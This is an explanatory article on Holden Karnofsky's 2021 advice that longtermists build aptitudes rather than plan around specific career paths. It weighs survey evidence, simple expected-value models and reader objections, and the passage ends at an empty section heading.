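# Holden Karnofsky's "aptitude-agnostic" vision for longtermist careers

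## What did Karnofsky's 2021 post say about choosing a career?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find and do what helps others most. Many people in it accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation, gives career advice to people with aims like these. In June 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, offered the same readers a different approach in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (Karnofsky, 2021). He advised people to build an aptitude, his word for a cluster of skills that a person can build in many jobs and later apply to several causes. He also listed seven contributions open to anyone whose aptitude never leads to a longtermist job.

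Karnofsky knew the job market mainly as an employer and funder. He and Elie Hassenfeld had founded GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities. In 2018 he was executive director of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which then gave away more than $100 million a year (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*). Eleven days after the career post, *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* (Karnofsky, 2021) announced that Alexander Berger would share the top job. Berger led the work on global health, farm animal welfare and similar causes. Karnofsky kept biosecurity, risks from advanced AI, and efforts to get more people working to safeguard the long-run future, so drawing people into longtermist work was part of his job. Open Philanthropy was also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, as Rob Wiblin, that organisation's head of research, said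 when introducing *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (2021), a podcast interview about the post.

### Too few jobs to plan around

Karnofsky starts from the premise that longtermism was young, few jobs served its goals directly, and finding one open depended a lot on luck.

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy advertised for research analysts. Muehlhauser, in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, counted more than a hundred applicants who had very strong résumés and seemed to share Open Philanthropy's mission. Candidates faced a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview, and twelve people then went through a three-month trial. Open Philanthropy hired five people, fewer than one for every twenty strong applicants.

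Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had not defined its work well enough to take on most of even the strongest candidates, and that it struggled to tell quickly which of them could contribute. He did not blame the applicants. Karnofsky described longtermism as a whole to Wiblin in similar terms. He said funders had plenty of money but too few people who could run good projects or judge other people's, and longtermists had no long list of concrete changes they wanted to see. On this account, more keen applicants would not have produced many more jobs.

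A pseudonymous applicant described the other side of the process in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The applicant had ranked 16th among roughly 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In twelve months, they applied for twenty posts in longtermism, movement building and grantmaking, which took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offers. A reader who replied had done better, spending at least 220 hours on changing career in 2018 and receiving several rejections and three offers, two of them for short programmes. The reader said such a long search had been possible only because of savings of more than $10,000 and well-off parents.

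An applicant learns very little from rejections like these. The applicant may have lacked the ability, the employer may have had no good way of seeing it, or someone else may have been slightly better that month. Karnofsky's main complaint about planning a career around one role or cause is that the plan can fail by chance and leave the person with little idea what to try next. He thinks building an aptitude makes it easier to start learning what kind of work suits you, though he does not promise that it makes the desired job easier to get.

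### Paths and aptitudes

Karnofsky uses "path" to mean a career plan aimed at a particular role, often in a particular cause or organisation. He believes most people guess wrongly about where they will be in ten years, so the endpoint is the least reliable part of any plan.

Talking to Wiblin, Karnofsky imagined two project managers. One is learning skills in the hope of managing projects at an EA organisation. The other has no plan and is trying to find out whether he is good at project management and to get better at it. Twenty years later, the EA organisations turn out not to need project managers, but an AI company outside the movement has a job that nobody foresaw. The job requires many of the same skills and gives a valued employee a voice in important decisions.

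Both managers now have twenty years of experience and could apply for the same job, so the example only works if the question each of them asks changes what they do along the way. Someone who keeps checking whether he is any good at project management will leave early if he isn't, while someone following a plan may stay in work that suits her badly because it is part of the plan.

Wiblin wondered whether an aptitude was just career capital, 80,000 Hours' term for skills, contacts, credentials, character and savings that put a person in a better position to have impact later. Karnofsky agreed that it was one kind of career capital, but he wanted beginners to start by choosing between aptitudes such as project management, research and communication, rather than between causes such as AI and biosecurity. Unlike choosing a cause, choosing an aptitude helps a new graduate work out which job to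 apply for and how to judge a year later whether things are going well. Jobs in all three of these aptitudes are also easy to find.

All of this assumes that skills carry over from one field to another. Wiblin had doubts, since hiring often depends on knowing the field and the people in it. Karnofsky conceded the point for policy advisers, who must at some stage master their subject, but thought it much less true of managers. Many of the best AI scientists he knew had started in biology or physics, and his wife, Daniela, had learned to manage people at technology companies before she moved into AI. Karnofsky said that his views on careers came mostly from looking at people who were doing great things and asking how they got there. That sample would leave out people who built the same skills but never found a use for them in longtermist work, so his examples are weaker evidence than they seem.

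### The nine aptitudes

Karnofsky describes nine aptitudes that he thinks have relatively high potential to serve longtermist goals directly, and he is sure he has missed some.

- Organisation building is the generally useful work that any organisation needs, such as managing people and projects, recruiting, fundraising and accounting. Karnofsky particularly likes small organisations that are growing, because a newcomer there gets to try many things.
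- Politics and bureaucracy means rising to an influential position in a government, or in an institution such as the World Bank, and using it to give the long-run future more weight in decisions.
- Research on core questions means working out, for instance, which causes matter most or when transformative AI is likely to arrive. Karnofsky considers this one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at, because it takes so much self-direction.
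- Communication means getting well-grounded ideas across to a particular audience, ideally one that you understand better than most longtermists do. Any job that involves regular contact with that audience is good practice, whatever the subject.
- Entrepreneurship means founding an organisation and building it until it can do without you. Karnofsky would wait until there is some specific organisation that you badly want to exist.
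- Community building means bringing people with shared interests together through introductions, meetups and events. Most people can start in their free time, with people they already know.
- Software engineering is useful at AI companies, including for research on making AI safe, and at organisations that do heavy data analysis. It also pays well, which suits would-be donors.
- Information security means protecting information from people who would steal or alter it, which matters for work on AI and on biological risks. In 2021 Karnofsky knew of few effective altruists with advanced careers in it.
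- Academia means a doctorate, publications and, with luck, a professorship, from which a scholar can study longtermist questions, advise policymakers and introduce students to the ideas.

He admits that the information security and academia aptitudes are hardly different from career paths. Becoming an economics professor, for example, requires getting a doctorate in economics, and he told Wiblin, "My framework has nothing to add."

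### How to tell whether you are on track

For most of the nine aptitudes, Karnofsky suggests signs of being on track that people can check within a few years. In organisation building, these include raises, promotions and good performance reviews. He gives most weight to whether people's closest colleagues would write them a glowing reference, and to whether those colleagues and their organisation are impressive. He thinks that early on, doing the job well matters more than believing in the employer's mission, as long as the work is reasonably enjoyable.

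Research has no such ladder, so Karnofsky proposes milestones. One is setting aside time and producing writing, which he expects many people to find the hardest part. Another is believing that you have made several new, valid points of some importance. A third is that at least a few people whose judgement you respect agree, and that you are forming connections that could lead to funding or a job. His very rough guess is that someone with an excellent fit should mostly reach these milestones after a year of full-time work, or two to three years at one day a week. The part-time schedule adds up to 0.4 to 0.6 of a working year, which he explains by the thinking people do in the background between sessions. He counts from when a person first sets aside time, whether or not that time is productive.

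Karnofsky allows community organisers one to three years to play a major part in creating a group that meets regularly. By then, the group should have attendance in double digits and include a handful of highly promising people who seem likely to devote much of their careers to longtermist work.

Some of these signs are more informative than others. A promotion comes from an employer who has money at stake and no particular interest in longtermism. A researcher who posts on the EA Forum is judged by a small circle of readers with shared tastes, and a cool reception there may reflect the topic as much as the researcher's talent. Karnofsky partly acknowledges this, noting that a "dissident" whom the leading organisations ignore may still find support elsewhere. When Wiblin asked why early success at an aptitude should be more reliable evidence than early progress along a path, he replied, "I'm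 not really sure why I think that, to be honest." The best reason he could offer was that a project manager who keeps winning promotions will probably keep improving, whereas a good first year of a twenty-year plan is little evidence of how year fifteen will go.

### Does skill matter more than the choice of aptitude?

Karnofsky mostly declines to rank the nine aptitudes by how much good they do. He thinks that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them". In his view, an outstanding, one-of-a-kind talent at any of them has enormous expected impact, and a successful, high-performing person has very high expected impact. Someone barely hanging on to a job probably has less than either, however important the job looks on paper.

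One way to make the claim exact is to treat a person's impact as v × p, where v is the value of average work in an aptitude and p is how the person's output compares with that average. In these terms, Karnofsky is betting that p varies much more than v does across his nine aptitudes. A few months earlier, Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, had reviewed the considerable research on p in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021). They found that the variation in p depends heavily on the work. Among cooks, mail carriers and others in less complex jobs, the top 1% of workers account for 3 to 3.7% of output, so a typical member of that group does three to four times as much as the average worker. Among start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the total market value.

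Researchers call a distribution "heavy-tailed" when outliers contribute a large share of the total, but that share can vary widely. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. The top 1% then produce a share of Φ(σ − 2.33), where σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They produce about 2% of the total when σ is 0.3, 9% when it is 1, and 75% when it is 3. Differences in skill could outweigh almost any other consideration when σ is 3, but few when it is 0.3. Daniel and Todd therefore advise people to ask how heavy a tail is.

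A large spread in results also helps people choose a career only if they can predict how well they will do. Todd makes this point in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) with the example of a lottery, where outcomes are hugely unequal but every ticket starts with the same chance. The best evidence of predictable differences comes from science. Past citations predict future citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later success in mathematics. Todd estimates that in a field like that, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. Outside science, Daniel and Todd guess that large, partly predictable differences are common in complex work whose output can scale, but they call this debatable and were slightly less confident after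 the review than before it.

Evidence on the other aptitudes is patchier. Daniel and Todd repeat the common view that some software engineers produce ten times as much as others. A researcher who studied programmers at the Software Engineering Institute disputes this in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020). Only half the variation in the effort a program took came from differences between programmers, and the rest came from the same programmers doing better at some times than at others. The best and worst programmers were seldom the same from one program to the next. The study measured effort, though, and a programmer's value also depends on what the program is for.

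On entrepreneurs, a reader of Daniel and Todd cited figures from a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with the lowest rating did. Another reader pointed out that the raters could identify roughly the top 2% but could hardly distinguish between the ideas just below. For the kind of research Karnofsky has in mind, Muehlhauser reported that Open Philanthropy usually couldn't judge a candidate's fit well until about two months into the trial. If an employer needs that long, a student's guess about their own fit can't be very reliable. This supports Karnofsky's advice to try the work and watch the results, rather than hope to pick the right aptitude by thinking about it.

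Measured success can exaggerate differences in impact too. One commenter on the review argued that an author who stays on the bestseller list 25 times longer than the median is probably only a little better, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Similarly, if a slightly better paper gets the citations that would otherwise have gone to its nearest rival, the world gains only the small difference between the two.

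Nobody in this literature has measured v, the other half of the comparison. Karnofsky says his estimates would be "pretty wild guesses", sensitive to which causes he currently favours. Studies that compare different people in one job also don't show how much one person's performance would vary across several jobs, which someone choosing between aptitudes needs to know. General mental ability predicts performance in many fields, so a person who would be excellent at one aptitude may be quite good at three others. The choice between them then depends more on v than Karnofsky suggests. The evidence makes his claim plausible for research and start-ups, but the claim still rests on his impression for management, government and community building.

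He gave a more cautious version in the interview. He said that what people can know about the best cause or path would "usually not" outweigh how good they are going to be at the work, or at least that the two are "quite competitive". He also said that he was talking only about "those specific aptitudes", and that plenty of others are far less likely to lead to good results. He thought that someone who shares his view of AI's importance and has two exciting offers, one of them in AI, should take the AI job. He would also recommend AI research over professional basketball to almost anyone who wants to do a lot of good, except a future most valuable player who would barely finish a doctorate.

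### Two rules of thumb and a warning

Karnofsky offers two rules for choosing among the nine aptitudes. The first is to minimise N, the number of people whose skill at the aptitude is in greater demand than yours, or less formally, to do what you'll succeed at. This rule favours small fields, since the fortieth most sought-after person in a field of two hundred has a lower N than the thousandth in a field of a million, despite a far worse percentile. That seems right for someone entering a young and neglected line of work. Applied to every skill, the rule would also favour becoming the world's leading expert in something useless, so it matters that Karnofsky had already narrowed the list.

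His other rule is "take your intuitions and feelings seriously". People often know which kind of work they want to try next, and he thinks an estimate of impact usually shouldn't override that. People learn faster when they are curious, he argues, and an aptitude takes years to build, so they should enjoy the work. He told Wiblin about people who force themselves into the job with the highest calculated impact, burn out, and end up doing what they could have done from the start. He doesn't claim that people's intuitions are correct, and he expects most good careers to include jobs that turned out very different from what the person expected.

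Karnofsky closed the post by warning readers not to rely on it. He had spent much less time on the subject than 80,000 Hours had, and he wanted readers to use several frameworks. He discouraged "taking advice", which he defined as making a radically different decision because of what you imagine some particular person would want you to do. An adviser can easily miss something important about a stranger's personality or situation. In conversation with Wiblin, he said the person choosing already has 80% of the relevant information, then corrected the figure to 99%. He also asked readers not to treat his preferences as instructions. Those hoping for a job or grant from Open Philanthropy had an obvious reason to do so, because he was its chief executive.

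## What can people contribute if their skill never leads to a longtermist job?

Karnofsky expected that some of his readers would never do direct work, meaning a job whose tasks serve a longtermist goal, such as AI safety research. Some would be best at something with no obvious longtermist use. Others would build one of his nine aptitudes and still not find a direct-work job. For all of them he wrote an "aptitude-agnostic vision", a list of seven ways people can strengthen longtermism whatever their skill or job.

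In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, his interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky called this vision a "backstop". He argued that people who become very good at something will do some good even if they never get the job they want. When he advises people, he waits until they are very good at their work and have stopped growing quickly, then looks for a way for them to work on AI. If he can't find one, he describes the vision to them and keeps their names on file.

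### The seven contributions

Four of the contributions involve other people, and the simplest is talking about longtermist ideas with people one already knows. Friends and colleagues may listen to an unfamiliar idea when it comes from somebody they respect. A person who often has these conversations may also learn how to explain longtermism to a particular group, such as lawyers or engineers. Karnofsky warned against promoting the ideas aggressively or in ways that might annoy friends, and expected well-connected people to find natural opportunities to bring them up.

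He also encouraged people to attend and host events, from dinners and local meetups to EA Global, the movement's main conference series, and not only for their own benefit. He wanted newcomers to enjoy themselves straight away and meet people they respect. An accomplished professional can therefore improve an event by being there and by telling the organisers what went badly.

Karnofsky uses "role model" to mean a well-informed, committed and vocal longtermist whom people outside the movement are also glad to know. An ardent longtermist whom colleagues avoid may do harm, and even a much-admired surgeon does nothing for longtermism if she never mentions it.

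Karnofsky also wanted people to be vocal "customers" of the EA and longtermist communities, saying what makes them feel unwelcome and which events they value. Someone from an unusual background notices problems that regulars miss, and fixing those problems helps keep similar people in the community. This feedback only helps if somebody acts on it. One reader commented on the post that its focus on longtermists felt unwelcoming, and Karnofsky added a link to an explanation.

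Karnofsky felt "a bit odd" about including the fifth contribution, raising children, and said he wasn't telling anyone to have them. He believes that raising children takes a lot of work and probably makes the long-run future better in expectation, though he doesn't argue for this. He also guesses that longtermist parents push the community to be more family-friendly, which he considers a significant benefit.

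Donating comes sixth, because Karnofsky thought people had overemphasised earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income). Donors to global health could send very large sums to GiveWell's top charities, but longtermists had no obvious equivalent. He didn't recommend particular funds, since a longtermist giving opportunity can look very appealing at one time and much less so later. People who aren't excited by any donation could invest the money and give later, or enter a donor lottery.

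In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution, so someone who contributes $5,000 to a pool of $100,000 has a 5% chance of directing the whole sum. On average they direct as much money as they would have alone, but only the winner has to research where to give it. Karnofsky liked both options because they spare people from agonising over donations every year.

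Karnofsky told Wiblin that earning to give "looks a lot worse than it used to", especially for longtermists, but isn't worthless. Open Philanthropy had once planned on providing more than half of all the longtermist money there would ever be. Karnofsky thought this was unhealthy, and the power it gave him made it hard to deal with people in the community. Donors who look for their own giving opportunities make the community less dependent on one funder, which is a reason to value them even when money is plentiful.

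Finally, people can be financially, psychologically and socially ready to leave their job for direct work when the need arises. Karnofsky regards this readiness as a large part of the good that someone in an unrelated job can do.

### What success adds

Karnofsky thinks being successful and satisfied at work probably helps with all seven. Success gives people standing, so others take their ideas seriously. It also brings contacts, because people who are very good at their jobs get to know others like them. He gave Wiblin the example of AI companies looking for impressive board members, many of whom had made their names in other fields. Someone whose skill never leads to direct work may still meet, through that skill, capable people whom no full-time longtermist would have met.

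Wiblin worried that people who will never be exceptional might keep improving at whatever they do best, without gaining the benefits of being at the top, and pass up work that matters more. Karnofsky was a little worried too, but thought his advice would "scale down okay", since people who are good at their work know other good people and have more influence than those who are merely okay. He admitted he hadn't built a model of this.

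Some of the benefits seem to depend less on career success than others. A moderately successful accountant can host a good dinner, give useful criticism of a conference and save some money, but she is unlikely to be offered a seat on an AI company's board. The vision is open to people with any aptitude, but it offers much less to someone who is struggling at work and has few admirers and no savings.

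### Do friends, groups and events bring people in?

Spreading longtermist ideas is useful only if some of the people who adopt them eventually do useful work or donate. Suppose each new longtermist contributes *d* units of work or donations and brings in, on average, *k* others who do the same, where *k* is less than one. The total from one recruit is then *d* + *dk* + *dk*² + …, which equals *d*/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.5, the total is twice the recruit's own contribution. If *d* is zero, the total is zero whatever the value of *k*. Recruiting also adds little if the recruits all want the same few jobs, as Open Philanthropy's applicants did in 2018.

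The most detailed evidence on how people get involved comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, describes the respondents as a subset of people doing, or interested in, priority longtermist work. Open Philanthropy chose them mainly by asking well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people with especially promising careers. It invited 242 people and offered each $200 to complete a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, and 217 (about 90%) completed it.

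Rose read the respondents' accounts of how they first learned about EA or related ideas. Open Philanthropy reported that a friend, partner, relative or other personal contact played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%). The share falls to about 26% if we count only cases where the contact was central and exclude friends who merely recommended something to read. No introducer came up more than twice. This suggests that many different people made introductions, rather than a few gifted recruiters, which fits Karnofsky's picture.

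Respondents also listed whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and picked the four most important items. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose gives roughly 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to direct interactions with specific people, 15% to books and other content, and 10% to groups and discussion platforms. These shares cover only the 38% or so of the 867 answers that Open Philanthropy could match to a specific person, organisation, work or platform. The rest included things like a supportive family or "the EA community". Specific people accounted for only about 12% of all the answers, and some of these people were professionals. For instance, when a respondent credited coaching from 80,000 Hours, Rose divided the credit equally between the organisation and the coach.

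The ranking of local and student groups depended on how Rose asked. When respondents named influences from memory, groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. When they worked from a list of 34 influences, groups came fourth or seventh, depending on the measure. Events also did well, since most of the credit respondents gave the Centre for Effective Altruism was for its EA Global conference and the regional versions.

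Open Philanthropy reported that university groups accounted for about 65 to 75% of the benefit that respondents attributed to groups, and that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 40 to 55%. A fair number of respondents had founded or organised the groups they credited, and some said that running the group had drawn them further in. These findings are better evidence for organising students at a few leading universities than for hosting dinners in mid-career.

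The EA Survey covers a much broader sample. Rethink Priorities' *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited anybody engaged with the EA community, "however loosely", and 2,078 people responded. When asked where they first heard of EA, 17.9% chose a personal contact, 15.8% chose 80,000 Hours and about 8% chose a local or university group. When asked to tick everything that had been important in getting them involved, 59.2% ticked 80,000 Hours, 45% personal contact with effective altruists, and 30.6% an EA group. The first question allowed only one answer and the second allowed several, so the rise from 17.9% to 45% doesn't prove that personal contacts matter more for deepening an interest than for starting one.

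Among highly engaged respondents, 60.9% said that personal contact had been important, compared with 26.5% of others. For EA Global, the figures were 24.9% and 3.3%. Friends and conferences may have made them more committed, but committed people also make more friends in the movement and go to more of its conferences. Personal contact was also one of the most common answers in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* when people chose what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact.

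All these figures come from people who joined. Rose calls the Open Philanthropy results "primarily data about success stories", and neither survey would have reached people who had been put off entirely, for example by a friend who talked about longtermism too much. Seventy-nine introductions would be an excellent result from 200 conversations but a poor one from 20,000, and nobody knows how many conversations there were. Some of the 79 might also have found the ideas on their own a year later.

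People's memories of what influenced them are unreliable too. When Rose examined 50 respondents, about 20% had named an organisation, work or platform among their four most important factors, but later ranked a different one above it. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged, when discussing the best age to hear about EA, that people may remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to the ideas than they were. The surveys make it plausible that personal contacts bring in a substantial share of longtermists, but an individual can't use them to predict how many friends she is likely to interest, or how many she might put off.

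### What is readiness to switch worth?

Karnofsky asked Wiblin to imagine a successful person whose job seems to have nothing to do with longtermism. One day someone tells them that their skill matters after all, but that they must join a strange organisation, take a large pay cut and perhaps move house. They might be too comfortable to accept, or they might agree at once because they have savings, have deliberately cultivated a willingness to leave, and have enough longtermist friends not to feel lost. Karnofsky thinks it is very hard to be the person who says yes, and that good physical and mental health improves the odds.

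Karnofsky thought that somebody who is respected and ready to switch had higher expected impact than somebody "barely hanging on" to a job that everyone on the EA Forum admires.

Some invented numbers show when this is true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that direct work will one day need an excellent outsider's skill, and that she would produce 100 units of good if she switched to it. Let *r* be the probability that she can switch when the need arises. Her expected impact through direct work is 0.10 × 100 × *r*, or 10*r*. A struggling insider produces 5 units for certain, so the outsider's expected impact is higher only if *r* is above 50%. If her direct work would be worth only 40 units, her expected impact is 4*r*, which is less than the insider's 5 even if she is certain to be able to switch.

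An *r* of 50% is harder to reach than it sounds, because switching takes money, willingness and contacts, all at the same time. If the outsider has an 80% chance of having each when she needs it, and the three are independent, *r* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With a 70% chance of each, it is only 34%. Someone who prepares in one respect will probably prepare in the others, which makes *r* somewhat higher than these figures.

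The 10% chance of an opening also depends on the skill. Replying to a reader, Karnofsky said he expected a future "crunch time" to bring openings for people high up in AI labs or government, people who can run large organisations, and people with big audiences or networks. He didn't expect the same opportunities for generalists who were merely willing to drop everything. So 10% might be too low for an experienced manager and is probably far too high for a concert pianist. Readiness to switch is most valuable for people who have one of the nine aptitudes but no suitable job. People with other skills have to rely more on the remaining six contributions.

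Karnofsky made a bolder claim in the post than in the interview. He wrote that someone with rare skills who is really prepared to switch will often have more expected impact "via direct work alone" than an insider who isn't performing excellently, sustainably or flexibly. In the interview, he also counted the outsider's good influence on other people. If that influence is worth 3 units, she has more expected impact than the insider when 10*r* + 3 is greater than 5, which means *r* exceeds 20%.

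Both versions change both the person's performance and the job. If the insider were as good as the outsider, he would produce 100 units, while she could expect at most 10 from direct work. If the outsider were as weak as the insider, she could expect at most 0.5 units, compared with his 5. At equal performance, then, a longtermist job in this example is worth at least ten times as much as readiness to take one. Karnofsky's comparison gives people a reason to stay outside if they would thrive there and barely cope in a longtermist job, but not if they would do equally well in either place.

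The insider's 5 units may also overstate his contribution. If his employer turned away an applicant who would have produced 20 units, longtermism lost 15 by hiring him, minus whatever good the other applicant did elsewhere. That would strengthen Karnofsky's case, but it assumes that the employer could have recognised the better applicant, which Open Philanthropy found difficult.

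## How did readers respond, and which objections hold?

Readers on the EA Forum mostly liked the post, which Karnofsky published on 4 June 2021. It has 37 comments and a score of 464 from readers' votes. In June 2022, Lizka placed it first in *Intro to career choice*, a reading list on the Forum. Another career framework on that list, *SHOW*, scored 231. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI risk, includes the post among its audio readings, and a 45-to-60-minute reflection exercise is based on it. The post is also available in Japanese.

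Some advisers found Karnofsky's post useful. One wrote on the Forum that the longer they spent giving career advice, the more they preferred starting with aptitudes, because an aptitude keeps its value if you change your mind about causes. Another, who advises students, agreed and pointed out that students can test aptitudes through clubs, jobs and schoolwork. These comments are good signs that the post is easy to use, but they don't show whether it led anyone to a better career.

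### The reply from 80,000 Hours

A reader asked 80,000 Hours how far its advice differed from Karnofsky's. A staff member said they agreed with the "vast majority" of what he said about which talents to develop. They thought he might give more weight than 80,000 Hours does to personal fit, meaning how well a person is likely to do in a kind of work compared with others who might do it. But they found it hard to separate real disagreements from differences in emphasis.

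The difference over fit was old. Years earlier, 80,000 Hours had interviewed Karnofsky about whether effective altruists should mainly try to be good at their jobs, and he had said that fit should be a top priority, especially early in a career. Wiblin thought Karnofsky had put the point even more sharply then.

The staff member also admitted that 80,000 Hours' five career categories seemed too broad and were often overshadowed by its list of priority paths. They liked Karnofsky's more specific list and could imagine adapting parts of it. In February 2024, 80,000 Hours published a series on skills that credits his post as a partial inspiration. A year later, it put him first in *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a compilation of career advice from 16 podcast guests.

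80,000 Hours' praise is somewhat weaker evidence because Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. The organization's criticism of its own categories is better evidence, since it could easily have left that out of a polite reply.

### Is conventional success a good guide?

Linch, a Forum user who had shared the post with interns, doubted that people should trust conventional success so much. Among the longtermists Linch knew, more than 60% of those with doctorates from top programmes regretted completing them, and more than 80% of those with medical degrees had regrets.

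Karnofsky replied that he hadn't meant people should collect the most impressive credentials they could. He is sceptical of advanced degrees unless someone is confident they want a career that requires one. For organisation building, he had emphasised raises, promotions and good relationships with colleagues, which may mean little to an outsider.

Max Daniel, whose review with Todd covered differences in performance, had praised the post for encouraging "success by conventional metrics". After reading Linch's comment, he decided that the phrase was wrong and that what mattered was whether people were learning a lot, working close to the limits of their ability, and impressing those around them. A doctorate can fail on all three counts if the supervisor is a poor mentor or the work exercises only a few narrow skills.

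Linch's percentages are rough impressions of a circle of friends and colleagues. Many of them have probably left the field they trained in, which makes them more likely to regret the training. Someone can also regret a doctorate that correctly showed them they were good at research. So the figures don't show that early success is a poor sign of talent, though they do show how easily people can mistake a credential for an aptitude. The German medical student's marks and publications, for instance, led to no offers.

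### Who is most useful in a crisis?

Linch also questioned whether long preparation is the best way to be useful at "crunch time", the period when decisions matter most. Many of those who profited most from early cryptocurrency trading were talented people who saw a rare opportunity and immediately changed their lives to take it. During the pandemic, some amateur forecasters and modellers did better than established experts. Linch had the impression that fairly junior people did much of the most important work in AI safety. If people like these do best in crises, working intensely on smaller emergencies may be better practice than spending 5 to 20 years climbing a competitive profession.

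Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed quickly where a problem is new and few others are working on it, and he accepted all three of Linch's examples. But he expected many openings at crunch time to require years of preparation. His examples were senior officials, experienced managers, people who have worked with large AI models for many years, and people who deeply understand the main risks. He thought people needed only to avoid becoming too attached to their current job or community, not to practise dropping everything.

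Daniel disagreed that willingness is simply a matter of choice, arguing that people get better with practice at seeing unusual opportunities and making radical changes to pursue them. The successful traders Daniel knew of had spent years developing relevant skills. Linch largely accepted this, though some traders had apparently got ahead by repeatedly flying to Korea and skirting its capital restrictions. Linch had also acknowledged that many of the successful traders were already excellent in finance or programming.

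Whether it is worth spending years building a skill depends on when the crisis comes. Suppose it takes ten years to become excellent at something, and the skill is worth nothing until then. If a crisis has a 5% chance of starting each year, a person has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being ready in time, so the preparation is worthwhile if it makes them at least 1.7 times as useful as a capable generalist who is ready now. If the yearly chance is 15%, they have only a 20% chance of being ready and must be about five times as useful.

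These invented figures understate the value of preparation, because half-developed skills are worth something. They also depend on the generalist being able to do the same kinds of work, which is often false. Nobody can become a trusted senior official in a month. Linch's objection is therefore strong for people who expect a crisis soon and are considering a long apprenticeship, but weak for roles that nobody can fill at short notice.

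### Permission to carry on as before

The harshest comment came from a reader who called reading the post "probably net-negative for my life plans". They had come away thinking they could live much as before while paying slightly more attention to a few aptitudes. Six months later, they considered that a bad plan. They thought people should first work out which skills the future needs and then build those, rather than build a skill and hope it proves useful.

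This reader accepted that Karnofsky's advice might suit a large audience, because if everyone in the community tried something as risky as founding a start-up, most would fail. But a few exceptional people might do far more good by taking such risks, and the reader worried that the post would discourage them. They also argued that serious career advice is unlikely to recommend almost exactly what you already planned to do, so you should be suspicious when it seems to.

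Karnofsky told Wiblin that in career calls he had often just given people "permission to do what they wanted to do anyway". He thought this was usually right because it spares them time in a job they can't stand.

The post also asks people to check their progress and change course if it is poor, and readers who skip that step follow only the comfortable half of the advice. Daniel took almost the opposite lesson from the post, that people should quit if things are going badly by ordinary standards, even if they work somewhere considered high-impact. Another reader, further into their career, argued that most of what people learn at work applies to any topic, and that a problem that looks hopeless today may have four possible solutions after three more years of experience. That reader thought the main danger was staying in a job after the learning stops.

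Even so, the objection has some force. Karnofsky's nine aptitudes cover a large share of graduate jobs, so almost anyone can find their existing plan on the list. The signs of being on track measure whether people are good at their work, but not whether the world will need it. Someone who is thriving gets no signal to reconsider until the later stage, when growth slows and Karnofsky thinks the mission should count for more. Somebody who expects transformative AI within a few years may not have that long. The reader is only one person, though, and also suspected that they were now investing too little in their long-term skills.

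### What about people who are merely good?

In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (August 2021), Wiblin raised a worry about people who will never be exceptional, and Karnofsky replied that his advice "scales down okay". Whether it does depends on how quickly the value of someone's work rises with their ability.

Suppose okay, good, great and exceptional people in a field produce 1, 3, 9 and 27 units of value. Each step up triples a person's output, so moving one step down is worthwhile only for a field more than three times as important. The rule is the same at every level, and Karnofsky is right. But if the figures are 1, 1.5, 4 and 27, an exceptional person should not become merely great unless the other field is nearly seven times as important, while a good person should accept being okay in a field just over one and a half times as important.

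Karnofsky said that employers want incredible people much more than great ones, great people much more than good ones, and so on, but this doesn't settle which set of figures is closer to the truth. If the gaps are widest at the top, as in many heavy-tailed fields, Wiblin's worry is justified for most people. Restricting the advice to the nine aptitudes limits the harm, and Karnofsky also warned against careers such as entertainment, where so many people want the same jobs that employers can treat them badly.

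The title of the next post on Lizka's list, by Ben West, is a useful warning: *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*. Someone who is the tenth most sought-after researcher in a community and its second most sought-after manager may be better at research than at management and still add more as a manager. Karnofsky's rule of minimising N correctly favours management here, since nine researchers are in greater demand than she is but only one manager is. His looser version, "Do what you'll succeed at", could easily lead her to choose research.

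Wiblin also found it strange that someone who thinks AI could determine the whole future would tell beginners not to worry much about their field. Karnofsky replied that his preference for AI jobs didn't extend to dull ones that teach people little. He said that if he had gone into AI at 23, he would have worked on approaches that later proved much less useful than deep learning, the method behind today's systems.

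This reply works well for people whose only AI option is a poor one and for anyone with decades ahead of them, but less well for those who can already get the job they ultimately want. Wiblin said that some 80,000 Hours readers in that position had gone into consulting instead, to build career capital. Karnofsky generally agreed that they should have taken the job, although he would still advise someone who loved statistics to go into statistics.

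### Who and what did the post leave out?

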